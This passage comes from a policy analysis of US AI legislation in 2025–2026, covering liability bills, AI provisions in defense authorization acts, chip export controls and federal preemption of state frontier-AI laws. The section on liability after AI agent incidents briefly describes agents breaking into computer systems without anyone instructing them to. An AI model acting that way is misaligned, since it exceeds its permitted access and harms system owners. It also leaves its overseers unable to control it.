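The amount would depend on how much more common near misses are than catastrophes. Suppose a company runs a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 of causing the $1 trillion disaster, and 1 in 100 of causing a near miss. The disaster would leave $900 billion unpaid, so the extra damages for each near miss should be

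$900 billion × (0.0001 ÷ 0.01) = $9 billion.

Over time, this charges the company for the part of the risk it would otherwise escape. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the true risk was 1 in 100,000, the right figure would be $900 million. If near misses were only five times as common as disasters, the figure would be $180 billion, and the company would be insolvent again.

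Constitutional law also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, a $9 billion award would be 900 times as much. Courts might still uphold such an award, because the Supreme Court has sometimes considered harm that could have happened, but Congress would be wiser to create a civil penalty. The AI LEAD Act would let the Attorney General seek civil penalties, although it doesn't set an amount or mention near misses.

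The Future of Life Institute's own proposal, published as model legislation in July 2026, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It treats frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Victims would no longer have to prove negligence, but they could still go uncompensated if the developer didn't have enough money to pay them.

### Support and committee action

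The public case for the AI LEAD Act focused on harm to children rather than catastrophic risk. The bill's findings mention teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Durbin linked the bill to bipartisan work on protecting children online. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which has represented families in chatbot cases, endorsed the bill and argued that product liability makes companies consider safety throughout development.

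Trial lawyers had obvious reasons to like the AI LEAD Act, since it would let successful plaintiffs recover their legal fees and would strike down many of the contract terms that keep cases out of court. Developers had equally obvious reasons to prefer the RISE Act. But self-interest is weaker evidence of support than an endorsement. The clearest industry opposition to any of the three bills was the letter against the Section 230 bill.

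The AI Futures Project, a safety group run by Daniel Kokotajlo, tentatively endorsed the RISE Act. Although it is odd for a safety group to support immunity for AI companies, the immunity covered only professional uses, and the model specification would reveal what developers were training their systems to do.

The RISE Act never left the Commerce Committee. A tracker page from AIP's FYI, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. The bill was supposed to take effect on December 1, 2025, but it had not received a vote by then.

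The AI LEAD Act went to the Judiciary Committee, where Durbin was the senior Democrat. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the referral as the bill's latest step. Senator Blackburn's 2026 draft contains product liability rules very similar to the bill's, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Neither the RISE Act nor the AI LEAD Act had become law by December 6, 2026. Durbin is retiring when this Congress ends, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new lead sponsor.

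### Liability after the AI agent incidents

By autumn 2026, liability had support from people who opposed most other AI rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

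Existing law may not settle who is responsible for what AI agents do. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks into a system without anyone telling it to. Stanciuc also reported Weil's concern that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, and that nobody would be legally responsible. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) cites Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security as saying it was also unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

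At Hawley's hearing on September 30, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was more optimistic about state tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which he called flexible enough for new situations. He still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, Roll Call reported.

Two new proposals differ on that point. A bill from Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, a standard close to negligence. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue, which would help people harmed by AI they never chose to use.

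Trahan plans to pursue liability legislation after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). It is unlikely to become law while Trump can veto it. Trump likes the idea of holding AI companies responsible for harm under existing law, but has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory new rules.

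## Defense authorization bills as a vehicle for AI provisions

A president who would veto a stand-alone AI bill may still sign the same text when it is a few pages of the NDAA, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. The defense bill sets military policy, renews bonuses that would otherwise expire and lets new construction projects begin. Very few members will vote against all of that over one section on AI, and sponsors of AI bills count on this.

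Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) calls the NDAA "a must-pass measure that funds the military." Separate appropriations bills actually supply nearly all the money, so troops would still get paid if Congress skipped the NDAA for a year. "Must-pass" describes Congress's 65-year habit of passing the bill annually, which is fairly safe to plan around.

### How a provision gets in or falls out

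The best place to start adding an AI provision to the defense authorization bill is in committee. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each write their own version, usually in late spring or early summer, and members can add provisions at the markup. A sponsor who sits on one of these committees, or has an ally there, can get text into the bill before most of Congress has seen it. The House committee finished its fiscal 2027 version on June 4, 2026, after arguments about the Iran war and how the Pentagon buys weapons, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026).

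The next chance to add a provision is on the floor. House members usually submit more than a thousand amendments, and the Rules Committee decides which ones get a vote. Any senator can file an amendment, but filing achieves little. For example, Grassley's whistleblower amendment was one of more than 200 filed on the same day in June 2026.

The bill's managers, normally the Armed Services chair and the senior member from the other party, combine amendments acceptable to both sides into a manager's amendment, which the Senate adopts as a whole. Sponsors of the included amendments don't need to win separate votes, but the managers won't include an amendment that could reduce support for the bill.

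The two chambers must then agree on one text, which in recent years they have mostly done without a formal conference committee. The chairs and senior minority members of the two Armed Services Committees, known as the "Big Four", negotiate in private with help from party leaders. They put the result into an unrelated bill already partway through Congress. The fiscal 2026 NDAA, for instance, replaced the text of a bill to remove a man's remains from a national cemetery in Texas. Both chambers then vote on the text, in practice without changing it.

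When a provision falls under another committee's jurisdiction, the negotiators normally ask that committee's leaders for consent, and an objection is often enough to keep the provision out. Export controls belong to the Banking Committee in the Senate and the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House. A chip bill therefore needs the support of about a dozen people: the Big Four, the chairs and senior minority members of those two committees, and the leaders of both parties in both chambers. The White House will be lobbying many of them.

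When a sponsor attaches a provision to a defense authorization bill, a single senator can no longer stop it by blocking unanimous consent. But any of those dozen people may be able to remove it without a vote or a public explanation.

### Fiscal 2025: human control of nuclear weapons

In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to choose or engage targets for a launch. The bill defined meaningful human control as human control over which targets the system attacks, and when, where and how.

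The bill never got its own vote, but in December 2024 Congress included a provision on the same subject in the fiscal 2025 NDAA. Section 1638, which Encode calls "our provision", makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three ways AI might do that: by affecting how the weapons work, by affecting how messages from commanders are checked, or by weakening the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

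The enacted section states a principle but lacks the original bill's means of stopping the Pentagon from building such a system. Suppose the Pentagon designed a system to launch missiles automatically if an attack destroyed Washington. Under the 2023 bill, spending money to use it would be unlawful, and officials who did so would risk violating the Antideficiency Act, which forbids spending that Congress hasn't allowed. Under Section 1638, the project would contradict national policy and members of Congress could complain, but the section provides no penalty and doesn't cut off the money.

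Section 1638, the enacted version, is broader than the 2023 bill in that it expressly covers the validation of messages. If an AI system checked whether a launch order was authentic and approved a fake one, the 2023 bill might not have applied, because people would still have chosen the targets and fired the weapon.

Neither text does much about bad advice from AI systems. An AI warning system could wrongly report 200 incoming missiles, and the president could have a few minutes to decide whether to respond. If the president ordered a launch and officers carried it out, humans would have controlled every step. This seems a more likely route to disaster than a computer that can launch missiles by itself, which no American government has said it wants.

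In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to both informing and executing the president's decisions. The human-action clause in Section 1638 covers only execution. Congress therefore wrote part of an existing policy into law, in softer language than the bill's sponsors had wanted. The section has some value because a later president can drop a posture review but not a statute, though it is much weaker than a funding ban.

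### Fiscal 2026: the GAIN AI Act

The next year's dispute was over chips. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, led by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have required sellers to certify, before exporting an advanced AI chip to China or another country of concern, that American customers had the first chance to buy it. Sellers would also have had to certify that they had no backlog of American orders, that the export would not create one, and that the foreign buyer was not getting better terms.

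How much this would have restricted exports depends on American demand. Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 chips to sell and a Chinese company wants 20,000 of them. If American customers have ordered 95,000, Nvidia can export 5,000. If they have ordered 120,000, it can't export any. A rule about priority therefore works almost like a ban when demand exceeds supply, as it did for Nvidia's best chips in 2025, but would do very little in a glut.

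Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed the measure along with Banks, and Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned for it. Microsoft also supported it. The company buys enormous numbers of AI chips, so it had a commercial reason to favor a rule that gave it priority over other buyers. Safety groups and China hawks liked that the measure would leave Chinese developers with less computing power. The sponsors could also present the act as help for American startups, which is easier to win support for than a new export ban.

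The Senate included the act in its version of the NDAA, which passed 77 to 20 on October 9, 2025. The House version had no equivalent provision.

Nvidia said the act addressed a problem that didn't exist, because the company never shortchanged American customers to serve foreign ones. If so, the certification should have required little more than paperwork from the company. Its opposition makes more sense if it expected American orders to exceed supply for a long time, or if it feared Congress would keep adding conditions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also opposed the act. He wanted other countries to build their AI on American chips, and thought strict export limits would push them toward Huawei.

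Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited the Capitol in early December 2025 and told reporters that the GAIN AI Act would hurt the United States. The negotiators released their text on December 7 without the act. The next day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, a much better chip than any the company had been allowed to sell there before.

Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the measure, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Lobbying was probably only part of the explanation. The White House sided with Nvidia and was about to approve sales that the act could have blocked. The act was also vulnerable because no House member had voted for it and the House negotiators had no text of their own to defend.

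The Senate passed the final bill, without the GAIN AI Act, on December 17 by 77 to 20, the same margin as for the earlier version that included it. A vote on the NDAA is weak evidence of support for any one provision, because senators who supported the act and senators who opposed it could have voted yes both times.

### What survived in December 2025

Trump signed the fiscal 2026 NDAA on December 18, 2025. The final law left out the GAIN AI Act, the Chip Security Act, and a proposal to override state AI laws.

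The enacted provision closest to safety groups' main concerns is Section 1535, which created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the Pentagon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The committee must study where advanced AI is heading, including technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence, and what America's rivals are doing. It must also work out how the Pentagon should adopt such systems and keep them under human oversight.

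Congress has ordered a committee of senior military officials to plan for artificial general intelligence, an idea many members would not have taken seriously in 2022. The committee can't demand a model from a private developer, test one before release or delay a release. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and the committee expires at the end of that year.

Other sections deal with AI that the Pentagon buys or uses. One sets up a team to develop a department-wide method for assessing AI models. Another orders the removal of AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Section 1513 calls for a security framework for AI contractors that covers dangers such as theft and tampering, and for the department to put the framework's requirements into its contracts.

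That last rule could matter outside the Pentagon, because a developer normally sells much the same model to the military and to everyone else. If it has to guard the weights against foreign spies for the military, its other customers benefit too. A company can avoid the rule by not selling to the Pentagon, but most large American developers want that business.

The law also restricts American investment in Chinese companies working on AI and other sensitive technologies. This provision applies to private investors, so the AI measures that survived went beyond the Pentagon's own operations. The investment rules had been under negotiation for years, however, and they placed no duties on companies developing AI in the United States.

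### Fiscal 2027: three chip bills

In 2026, supporters of chip controls tried again with three bills. The Chip Security Act would require location verification for chips. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern, and give Congress a say over other chip exports to them. The MATCH Act would press American allies to match US restrictions on selling and servicing the machines that make advanced chips.

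The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved versions of all three bills with support from both parties. By mid-July, the bills were set to go into the manager's amendment to the Senate NDAA, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. An early concession shortened the ban on chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell from two years to 18 months, according to the same report.

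Banks announced that he had "secured" the Overwatch Act's place in the bill, in a release carried by WBIW (*Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). This was premature, because a manager's amendment has no effect until the Senate adopts it, and on July 14 Democrats had voted against starting debate on the Senate bill because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not passed one.

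The House passed its defense authorization bill in July by 216 to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House bill contained no text like that of the three chip bills, so those bills were in the same weak position as the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

That close vote may have helped them, however. The final bill would probably need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Republicans didn't have 60 seats, so they would need Democrats. Warren and other Democrats wanted chip controls, so negotiators had more reason to include a provision that could win their votes.

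A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that Beijing rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The objection was unlikely to change many votes in Congress and may have pleased the sponsors.

Nvidia's objections were more likely to matter. In September, the company and its competitor AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The same approach had worked for Nvidia in 2025.

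### The Nvidia affair

In November 2026, reports said that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had been in a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. Beijing denied that she was a spy. Jensen Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later.

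The affair made a technical argument about export licenses into an issue on which members of Congress had to take a position. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that there was "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting China's access to advanced chips. Johnson's support was important because the House-passed bill had no chip provisions. A Senate aide told Reuters that congressional Republicans were keen to add new restrictions to the NDAA.

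The scandal deserves only some of the credit. The three bills had been headed for the manager's amendment since July, and on November 10, before the resignation, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) described three chip measures as already slated for possible inclusion. But the scandal did make it much harder to remove them quietly on Nvidia's behalf.

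Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was an important holdout. On December 3, he signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Shortly afterwards, he opened a televised hearing at which senators questioned Huang about smuggling. Banks reminded Huang of Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act, and Huang said he didn't recall calling the act harmful.

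Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and leaders in both chambers had already agreed to include all three bills, according to unnamed sources in a report by the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية, *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026). The sources said that the bills had changed only slightly, the MATCH Act most of all. An earlier version of that act would have banned companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the new version would let them do so with American permission. The administration would also have to negotiate with allies before imposing controls that reach beyond US borders. According to Faisal, the allies would have 150 days to comply.

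The negotiators had not released the combined text as of December 4, 2026, though the sources expected it within days. Neither chamber had voted on it by December 6.

### Will Trump sign it?

Trump had not said publicly by December 3 whether he would accept the three bills, but he had repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, so the main ban in the Overwatch Act largely matched his stated policy. The ban would also cost Nvidia less than it would have a year earlier, because the company had stopped selling licensed H200s to China and had told investors to expect no revenue from there.

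While in force, the statutory ban would still prevent Trump from changing the policy on Blackwells with an announcement, as he did for H200s in December 2025. If it took effect in late December 2026, it would last until at least June 2028.

The Overwatch Act's other main power looks weaker. Faisal reports that Congress would get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. If this works as it does for foreign arms sales, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution, which the president could veto. A president who had just approved a license would probably veto it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each chamber to override. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The 30 days would at least let members object publicly before the chips were shipped.

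Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump will have to sign "almost anything that is part of that defense bill" because he wants more defense spending and money for the Iran war (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 NDAA in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021. This supports West's view that the NDAA is hard to stop, but it also shows that Trump doesn't always feel obliged to sign it.

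This time, the president could also block the NDAA without risking an override. If it reached him after December 22, this Congress would end before his ten days to sign or veto it ran out, and the bill would die if he didn't sign it.

A veto may be the lesser danger, though. The White House defeated the GAIN AI Act without one, by lobbying the negotiators before the text was released. الاقتصادية notes that administrations usually press for final changes while the two chambers reconcile their bills. By its account, the chip bills had already come through that stage, which is why Scott's approval was such good news for their supporters.

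Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over chips. Steinhauser's group wants this kind of legislation, so his estimate might be a little high, but Scott's approval would justify an estimate above 65%. The final text could still be weaker than the sources suggested.

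### What the defense bill suits

The AI provisions that have succeeded in recent NDAAs mostly concern the military or China. Armed Services leaders know these subjects, and the provisions tend to cost little and are easy for members of both parties to defend to their constituents. Provisions that would impose duties on American AI developers have rarely succeeded.

Congress can use the NDAA to regulate private companies that have nothing to do with defense. The fiscal 2021 act included the Corporate Transparency Act, which required millions of ordinary companies to report their owners to the Treasury. It also included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, a largely civilian law on AI research. In both cases, the committees responsible for the subject had agreed on a text, which they had not done for licensing or compulsory testing of AI models.

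Attaching a bill like S. 2938, the testing bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, to the NDAA would therefore not make it easy to pass. Ted Cruz chairs the Senate committee that has the bill, and the negotiators would normally ask for his consent. The NDAA helps most when a bill has the support of the right committee leaders and lacks only floor time. The three chip bills fit that description by December 2026, and the bills for a voluntary AI testing center came fairly close in 2024.

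Bills tend to lose enforcement provisions as they move toward the NDAA. The nuclear bill lost its funding ban, and the Chip Security Act gained longer deadlines and more discretion for the Commerce Department, although some of those changes came before the NDAA negotiations. Prohibitions create opponents, and the easiest way to satisfy them is to change "shall not" to "should not" or ask for a report instead. The Overwatch Act was an exception, keeping its ban with only six months cut from its length.

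Closed negotiations also make it hard to know whom to blame for dropping a provision, whereas everyone knows which committee chair ignored a stand-alone bill. Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act between two lopsided votes, and no member had to go on record against it. Safety groups can't easily campaign against a decision they learn about from a 3,000-page text that Congress will pass within two weeks.

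Whether a weaker provision counts as a success depends on the original bill's purpose. Section 1638 applies only to the Pentagon, which is broad enough because the military is the only American institution with nuclear weapons to launch. But the section doesn't forbid anything, so it is best described as a small part of what the 2023 bill would have done.

Ordering a study can fully achieve a bill's purpose if the problem was a lack of information. Markey and Budd's 2023 bill on AI and biological weapons would have required only a risk assessment, so an NDAA section ordering one would have been enough. The Steering Committee is much further from what groups seeking licensing or mandatory tests wanted. Its report might persuade some members of Congress that stronger rules are necessary. But the committee's job includes considering the Pentagon's adoption of advanced AI, and it might equally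 recommend faster adoption.

Each Congress takes up two defense bills, so a sponsor whose provision is left out of the first NDAA can try again a year later. A stand-alone bill that fails to pass may have to wait until the next Congress. Banks failed in December 2025 with a measure that would have let China buy any chips Americans didn't want. Twelve months later, he was close to getting an outright ban on selling China the best chips.

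## Preemption of state law as the price of a federal standard

Outside the defense bill, sponsors of AI safety legislation came to rely on a trade in which Congress would impose duties on frontier developers and, in return, free them from some state AI laws. Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme.

Preemption would most directly affect California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents.

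### A moratorium, a ceiling and a floor

A moratorium temporarily bars states from regulating AI but sets no federal rule. A federal ceiling sets a national rule that states may not exceed. A federal floor sets a national minimum and lets states require more.

Suppose a developer discovers on March 1 that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights. New York requires a report within 72 hours, and suppose a federal standard would allow 15 days. Under a moratorium, no AI law would require the company to report the theft. Under a ceiling, the company would have until March 16. Under a floor, it would have to report to New York by March 4, and would probably send the same report to the federal government that day.

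A federal floor therefore lets the strictest state effectively set the standard for the whole country, which its supporters like and most companies dislike.

A federal ceiling can be stricter than some existing state laws. California allows 15 days for reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so a 72-hour federal ceiling would speed up reporting there. But it would also stop any state from later requiring reports within 24 hours.

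### How preemption took over the debate

In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI, including rules on hiring software and frontier models. None of the three frontier laws was in force yet, so the moratorium would have blocked them before they took effect.

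Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Marsha Blackburn, but she then abandoned the deal. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than that count suggests, because Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost.

President Trump revived the idea in November 2025, asking Congress to put it in the defense bill or pass it separately. House Republican leaders pressed for it, but the Armed Services leaders resisted, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. Jack Reed, the Senate committee's top Democrat, called it a giveaway to Big Tech. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House committee, objected that the committees responsible for the subject had not agreed on it. That objection was procedural, so a negotiated text might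 have satisfied him. The final defense bill left preemption out.

On December 11, Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order could not override state laws, since that takes Congress or a court, so it also called for a legislative proposal.

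The White House's March 2026 framework for Congress argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Under the framework, states could still protect children, prosecute fraud and decide how their own agencies use AI.

Safety groups spent much of this period defending state laws. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes ARI as a dominant group on one side of a $150 million lobbying war, but that sum covers both sides and doesn't show how much safety groups spent. ARI backed state laws because it expected states to act much faster than Congress. The strategy was reasonable, but a lot of lobbying went into preventing a federal law while the whistleblower and testing bills waited for a markup.

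### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to the Institute for Law & AI analysis *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to join him.

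The draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models with revenue above $50 million would have to publish a report on each new model and report any critical safety incident within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million would also have to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization, a private body that would examine their safety work every six months. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

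The draft also incorporated several earlier bills, including the Future of AI Innovation Act, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft's whistleblower section was much weaker than Grassley's bill. It protected reports of violations of federal law, as Bullock notes, but not reports of serious dangers that broke no law.

In exchange, states would lose, for three years, the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws, such as those on civil rights.

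That line is hard to draw. A state might require chatbots not to encourage children to harm themselves, and a company might be able to comply only by retraining its model. The law would then effectively regulate development, even though it was written to regulate a product in use. Bullock expects courts to look at the effect, citing a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Court held that the sales ban effectively regulated the slaughterhouses. On this reading, the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

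The draft would have preempted the three frontier laws, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. California's attorney general, for instance, could have enforced the new federal rules but not SB 53. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* incorrectly reported that the draft would not override the three laws. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, uses the gentler word "federalize" for them and reserves "preempt" for two other California laws, on training data and watermarks. Roll Call pointed out that the bill itself makes no such distinction.

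### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, the sponsors turned the safety part of the draft into a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with Trahan and four others as cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

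The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and says that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward it. The duties then depend on a company's size over the previous 36 months:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must also register, follow a published safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and regularly report on risks from its internal use of models.
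- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months.

The revenue tests leave a gap, and spending alone would be a better test of danger. A laboratory could raise $3 billion, spend all of it on training a powerful model, and sell nothing. With no revenue, it would not have to produce a framework, undergo an audit or report on internal use, although it would still have to report incidents.

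Verifiers would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a death, the expected harm is

0.001 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 billion.

If the model's expected benefits were $50 billion, a verifier could call the risk acceptable. Many people would disagree, especially those who get none of the benefits. The bill requires verifiers to consider the probability and size of both benefits and harms, though it doesn't require this specific calculation.

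If a verifier finds the precautions inadequate, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do. The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to follow the verifier's advice, though Commerce might be able to add that requirement by regulation.

The Secretary of Commerce would have a stronger power in emergencies, to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing but generally couldn't go to court until a final order was issued. Final orders would last 90 days and could be renewed. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so willfully could bring up to ten years in prison.

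The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a material chance of a disaster, such as more than 50 deaths. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could suspend a model because the risk exists today, even if the disaster is years away. A court would probably expect more urgency.

The bill would also limit improvised action by the White House. On June 12, 2026, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Under H.R. 9925, officials acting on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk would have to use the emergency procedure, but they might avoid it by citing another concern, such as espionage.

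The two 2026 texts rely on private verifiers where the earlier stand-alone bills relied on government tests:

| Text | Main check on models | Power to stop a model | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney bill, 2024 | Evaluation designed by the government, before release | Yes, before release, for five listed risks | Up to $1 million a day; prison for deploying a prohibited model |
| S. 2938, 2025 | Energy Department testing program | No | At least $1 million a day |
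| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Licensed private verifiers | No clear power | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Yes, at any time, for imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

The FRONTIER Act is stronger than either stand-alone bill against a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, since the Secretary could order the company's engineers to stop using it. The Act is weaker on releases, because a developer could put a new model on the market without any government test.

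### What states would give up

In a release carried by Capitol Releases, Trahan's office said the sponsors had narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of feedback. It does cover a narrower range of subjects. Section 9 of the bill bars states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. It expressly exempts laws protecting minors, so the Texas ban would probably survive. This time the sponsors also stated their targets openly in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, which says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

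But H.R. 9925 would make the preemption permanent, so it would last unless Congress voted to change it. The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, letting states regulate again unless Congress acted. Because Congress so often fails to pass AI bills, this change may matter more than the narrower scope.

The new 72-hour deadline matches New York's and is stricter than California's, so it removes the most obvious conflict in the June draft. A state would still be unable to require reports within 24 hours.

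The clause on incident reporting may also be too broad. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not only catastrophes or incidents involving frontier models. If a state required a small maker of diagnostic software to report wrong diagnoses, the company could argue that the FRONTIER Act overrides the state rule, even though the act would require nothing of the company. The clause's heading refers to "frontier AI", which would help the state, but the drafters could easily settle the question by adding those words to the clause itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raises a similar worry about laws protecting patients and consumers.

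Timing is a bigger problem, because the bill would create a short moratorium by overriding state rules before the federal requirements took effect. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, it would override state rules that day, but Commerce would have until August 28 to set up a system for receiving incident reports. Companies would not need a safety framework until March 2028, and the largest would not need a verifier until a year after Commerce licensed the first one able to take on a client. Delaying preemption until each federal duty begins would solve this.

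Commerce could also raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the federal rules would not cover it unless Congress passed another law.

### One rule for a national market

Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule affects people in Ohio who had no vote on it. Obernolte's office also presents the bill as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations".

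The complaint that companies face a patchwork of state laws is fairly weak for frontier safety laws. The transparency provisions of the three state laws are substantially identical, as Bullock notes, and a company can mostly comply with all three by writing one document and meeting the shortest deadline. The complaint would be stronger if 20 states each required their own audits. It is also stronger for laws on hiring, chatbots and privacy, but the FRONTIER Act leaves most of those in place.

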